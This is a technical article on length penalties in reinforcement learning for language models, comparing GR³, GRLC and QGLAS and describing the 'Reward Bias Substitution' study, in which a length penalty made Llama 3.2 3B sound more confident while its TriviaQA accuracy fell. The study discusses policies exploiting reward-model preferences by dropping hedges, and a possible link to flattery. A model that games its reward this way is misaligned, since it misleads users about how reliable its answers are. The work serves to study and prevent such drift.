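$$\tilde A_i = A_i + \lambda_g h_i, \qquad h_i = \frac{1}{c}\operatorname{clip}\left(\frac{L_{\text{ref}} - L_i}{L_{\text{ref}}},\; 0,\; c\right) \text{ if } A_i > 0, \text{ otherwise } 0.$$

$L_{\text{ref}}$ is the average length of the answers with positive advantages, and $c$ is the fraction of shortening beyond which the bonus stops growing. If $L_{\text{ref}}$ is 500 tokens and $c$ is 0.5, an answer of 400 tokens gets $h = 0.4$ and one of 600 tokens gets $h = 0$. Only answers with a positive advantage can receive a bonus, so the bonus never changes the sign of an advantage.

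The strength $\lambda_g$ adapts to each group:

$$\lambda_g = \frac{s_{\text{all}}}{\sigma_r}\left[\beta_{\max} - (\beta_{\max} - \beta_{\min})\,\frac{s_+}{s_{\text{all}}}\right].$$

Here $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, $s_+$ is the spread of rewards among the favoured answers, and $s_{\text{all}}$ is the gap between the group's highest reward and its lower quartile. The constants $\beta_{\min}$ and $\beta_{\max}$ bound the bonus and are unrelated to the KL coefficient. Brevity counts for more the closer the favoured answers are in quality.

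The table compares the methods at settings that cut length by about a third relative to training on quality alone. Scores are averages over three benchmarks, and lengths include any reasoning the model writes before its answer.

| Training | Qwen3 4B score | Tokens | GLM-4.7-Flash score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5 | 3,792 | 43.0 | 6,571 |
| Quality reward only | 32.0 | 4,207 | 60.3 | 7,199 |
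| GR³ | 29.2 | 2,824 | 55.1 | 4,780 |
| GRLC | 29.1 | 2,877 | 54.8 | 4,935 |
| QGLAS | 32.3 | 2,845 | 60.0 | 4,904 |

QGLAS kept essentially all of the average gain from training, and the other two methods kept 68% to 76% of it. But training on quality alone had lengthened answers by only about 10%, so the comparison mostly tests how far the methods can shorten answers below their starting length. QGLAS beat quality-only training on creative writing, which GPT-4.1 judged, but scored about a point lower on IFBench, a test of instruction following. Every trained version did worse on IFBench than the untrained model.

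"Quality" in all three methods means the reward model's score. Under QGLAS, length control never overrides that score, which is useful when the score is sound. If the reward model is biased towards long answers, QGLAS preserves that bias and can only counteract it by giving larger bonuses to the shorter of the favoured answers.

### Shorter answers, more confidence, less accuracy

Benchmark averages like these can miss changes in other traits. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes an experiment designed to find them. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO for 600 steps on UltraFeedback prompts. They subtracted $\lambda$ points from the Skywork reward model's score for every 100 tokens, with $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 or 8, and ran each setting with four random seeds. At $\lambda = 8$, an answer that is 50 tokens longer needs a reward model score 4 points higher to get the same total reward.

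| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model expresses | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, answering freely | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy on MMLU, multiple choice | unchanged | unchanged |

The third measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that the model's confidence does not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Training without a penalty did not change confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, which suggests that the penalty caused the changes. Tests of whether the model gives in when a user disagrees showed no significant change.

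A developer who tracked only length and MMLU would have called this a success. But TriviaQA accuracy fell 15 points, a large loss for a 17% reduction in length, while confidence rose only 4 points. If the confidence and accuracy figures refer to the same questions, the gap between them grew from 24 points to 43.

### How correcting one bias moves another

The researchers attribute the result to correlations between traits. A policy can shorten its responses by dropping hedges, and this doesn't lower its reward because the reward model gives higher scores to responses without them.

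A simplified model makes the mechanism precise. Suppose the reward is $a$ times length plus $b$ times confidence plus $w$ times true quality, with every trait normally distributed and measured in standard deviations. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between length and confidence in the reference policy's answers, and $\kappa$ the correlation between length and quality, with confidence and quality uncorrelated. If the developer removes the length term completely, the ideal policy's averages change by

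$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\rho\, a}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}} = -\frac{\kappa\, a}{\beta}.$$

If $a = 0.2$, $\beta = 0.1$ and longer answers tend to sound less confident, with $\rho = -0.3$, average confidence rises by 0.6 standard deviations. If longer answers also tend to be better, with $\kappa = 0.3$, quality falls by the same amount.

Removing the reward for length leaves the reward for confidence, $b$, unchanged. Long answers hedge more, so the reward for length had been holding confidence down, and confidence rises without it. A correction can therefore have side effects even if it removes exactly the intended bias. The paper describes optimization pressure as moving from one trait to another, but nothing in these formulas is conserved.

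A length penalty would have these side effects even if the judge had no length bias, and that may be closer to what happened in the experiment. The developers of the Skywork model had already curated its training data to counter a preference for length. The penalty was a fixed amount per token, set without estimating any remaining bias, so it may have overcorrected and rewarded brevity for its own sake. The experiment is good evidence of what a strong length penalty can do to a small model, but weaker evidence about a penalty matched to a measured bias.

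There is some evidence that length correlates with other traits in practice. The researchers analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to posts by Reddit users whom others had judged to be in the wrong. After controlling for the model and the post, answers that took the poster's side were on average 124.5 characters shorter than those that did not. A length penalty could therefore favour flattery, although the GRPO experiment found no such effect.

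### Why scores on fixed data can't reveal the difference

*Reward Bias Substitution* sorts the possible results of a correction by what happens to true quality and to the biases it did not target.

| True quality | Other biases stay the same | Another bias changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

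The researchers classify their GRPO result as harmful substitution, but that label depends on the four-point rise in confidence. If a developer considered such a small rise negligible, the same result would count as overcorrection.

Reward models are usually tested on a fixed collection of answers, such as RewardBench, while training acts on the answers that the policy itself writes. The paper proves that, because of this difference, the test results can be completely uninformative about the outcome of training. The proof applies the simplified model above, with $a = b = w = 1$, to four reference policies. All four cases have the same reward model, the same correction to it, the same test collection and the same true quality for every test answer. They differ only in the correlations within each policy's own answers.

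| Length and other bias ($\rho$) | Length and quality ($\kappa$) | Change in other bias | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | $+0.5/\beta$ | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | $-0.5/\beta$ | $+0.5/\beta$ | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | slightly above 0 | $-0.5/\beta$ | slightly negative | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | $-0.5/\beta$ | Overcorrection |

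Any score computed from the fixed collection must be the same in all four cases because its inputs are the same. This is true even if the benchmark's makers know the true quality of every answer. A better or larger test collection doesn't help either if it contains no information about the policy that the reward model will train.

In the third row, the other bias gets weaker. "Substitution" is an odd name for this, but the definition counts a change in either direction. Reversing the sign of $\rho$ makes the other bias stronger, which is the worrying case, and the proof still holds.

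Evaluation on fixed data also misses changes in the scale of the rewards. Most benchmarks check only whether a reward model ranks the better answer higher, and doubling all its scores doesn't change any ranking. But doubling them has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving $\beta$. Corrections usually change the spread of the scores, so they can also change how far training moves the policy without affecting benchmark accuracy.

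The theorem shows that the four outcomes can coexist with identical scores, but not how often they do, so it does not establish that benchmarks are useless. It also assumes that the test answers do not come from the reference policy. If they do, and the developer knows $\beta$, weighting each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ estimates how the trained policy would behave. This estimate is unreliable when training leads to answers that the reference policy rarely produces, which is when drift is worst.

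A companion theorem shows that it is enough to measure true quality and the untargeted biases on answers from policies trained with and without the correction. This follows almost directly from the definitions, and the difficult part is measuring true quality.

### What published corrections report

The researchers surveyed 30 papers on correcting biases in preference learning, and none reported enough to show that a mitigation succeeded. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though in two of these the drop appeared only when the researchers retested the methods. Twelve others measured a gain in the quality of the policy's own answers but did not track a stated set of other biases. The remaining thirteen did not measure the quality of the policy's answers. None of the 30 measured how confident the policy's answers were, though a length penalty is likely to affect this.

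This is a demanding standard. A correction may fail it only because the paper didn't record confidence, even if it fixed a length bias without harm. The new tests are stronger evidence that the gap matters in practice. One of them applied the curve-fitting method from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* to five reward models and used each to pick the best of several answers. Across all AlpacaEval prompts, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, which is the comparison that matters for training, the four newer models now preferred shorter answers, and in three of them the length preference was stronger than before the correction. On school mathematics, all five preferred longer answers, and the four newer models had a stronger length preference than before. The length-controlled win rate fell in two cases and rose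 in two others, and in one case accuracy on the mathematics problems dropped by 3.6 points.

### Would a quality gate have prevented it?

GR³ and QGLAS tie the benefit of brevity to the reward, which should protect accuracy when the reward measures accuracy. In mathematics with checked answers, a policy that saves tokens but makes more mistakes loses the whole reward for each wrong answer. The TriviaQA result, however, came from training on general chat prompts with a reward model that scored answers by how good they looked.

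With that kind of reward, a gate offers little protection against overconfidence. Suppose a group's answers average 60 tokens and one of them drops a 10-token hedge. At $\alpha = 0.5$, GR³'s length factor for that answer rises from 0.67 to 0.71. If the reward model also scores hedged answers lower, the reward rises too. QGLAS would not change the sign of the answer's advantage, but if the advantage is positive, the version without the hedge is more likely to qualify for the bonus. Scores for mathematics, writing and instruction following can't show whether this happened.

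A more promising feature of T-Tech's penalty is that it stops once an answer is within 10% of the baseline length. A penalty on every token keeps rewarding cuts even when an answer is already short and the remaining words are more likely to be a necessary caveat or a step of reasoning. It is unclear whether a threshold would have preserved accuracy in the Llama experiment. T-Tech's benchmarks covered chat, instruction following and tool use, but did not measure confidence.

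The Llama experiment also used only one 3-billion-parameter model, one reward model and one form of penalty, which limits how far its result generalizes. The size of the accuracy loss could easily be specific to this setup, since a larger model might lose fewer facts when it writes less, or might find other ways to save tokens. The direction of the effect on confidence seems more likely to generalize, because hedges use tokens in any model and reward models from several developers score them lower.

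### Fixing one bias per round

Iterative training makes it natural to correct biases one at a time. If answers get too long, the developer penalizes length in the next round, and if they then sound too sure, the developer penalizes confidence in the round after that. When each correction is a simple subtraction from a reward model that doesn't change, making the corrections one at a time, in any order, gives the same reward as making them all at once. But the policy changes between rounds, and so do the correlations between traits in its answers. The four cases in the proof differ only in those correlations, so a correction that worked in round 1 can overcorrect or shift another bias in round 3, even though the reward model and its benchmark scores are the same.

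Each round therefore needs its own check on the latest policy's answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness, and testing the correction on two policies of different origin. In iterative DPO, the developer can run a check before training, using the answers already sampled for the round. They can pick the best answer to each prompt with both the corrected and the uncorrected judge, then compare the two sets for length, hedges, agreement with the user and, on prompts with known answers, accuracy. This shows which way the round will push the policy, though not how far. The same comparison after training would show where the policy ended up. If the correction is a length term in the DPO loss, only the comparison after training is possible, because the term doesn't change the judge's choices.

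If accuracy falls, the developer can repeat the run with half or a quarter of the penalty. If either setting gives better results than no penalty, the original penalty was too strong. If every strength makes answers worse, length was carrying useful information, and the developer needs a way to tell padding from content instead of a smaller penalty.
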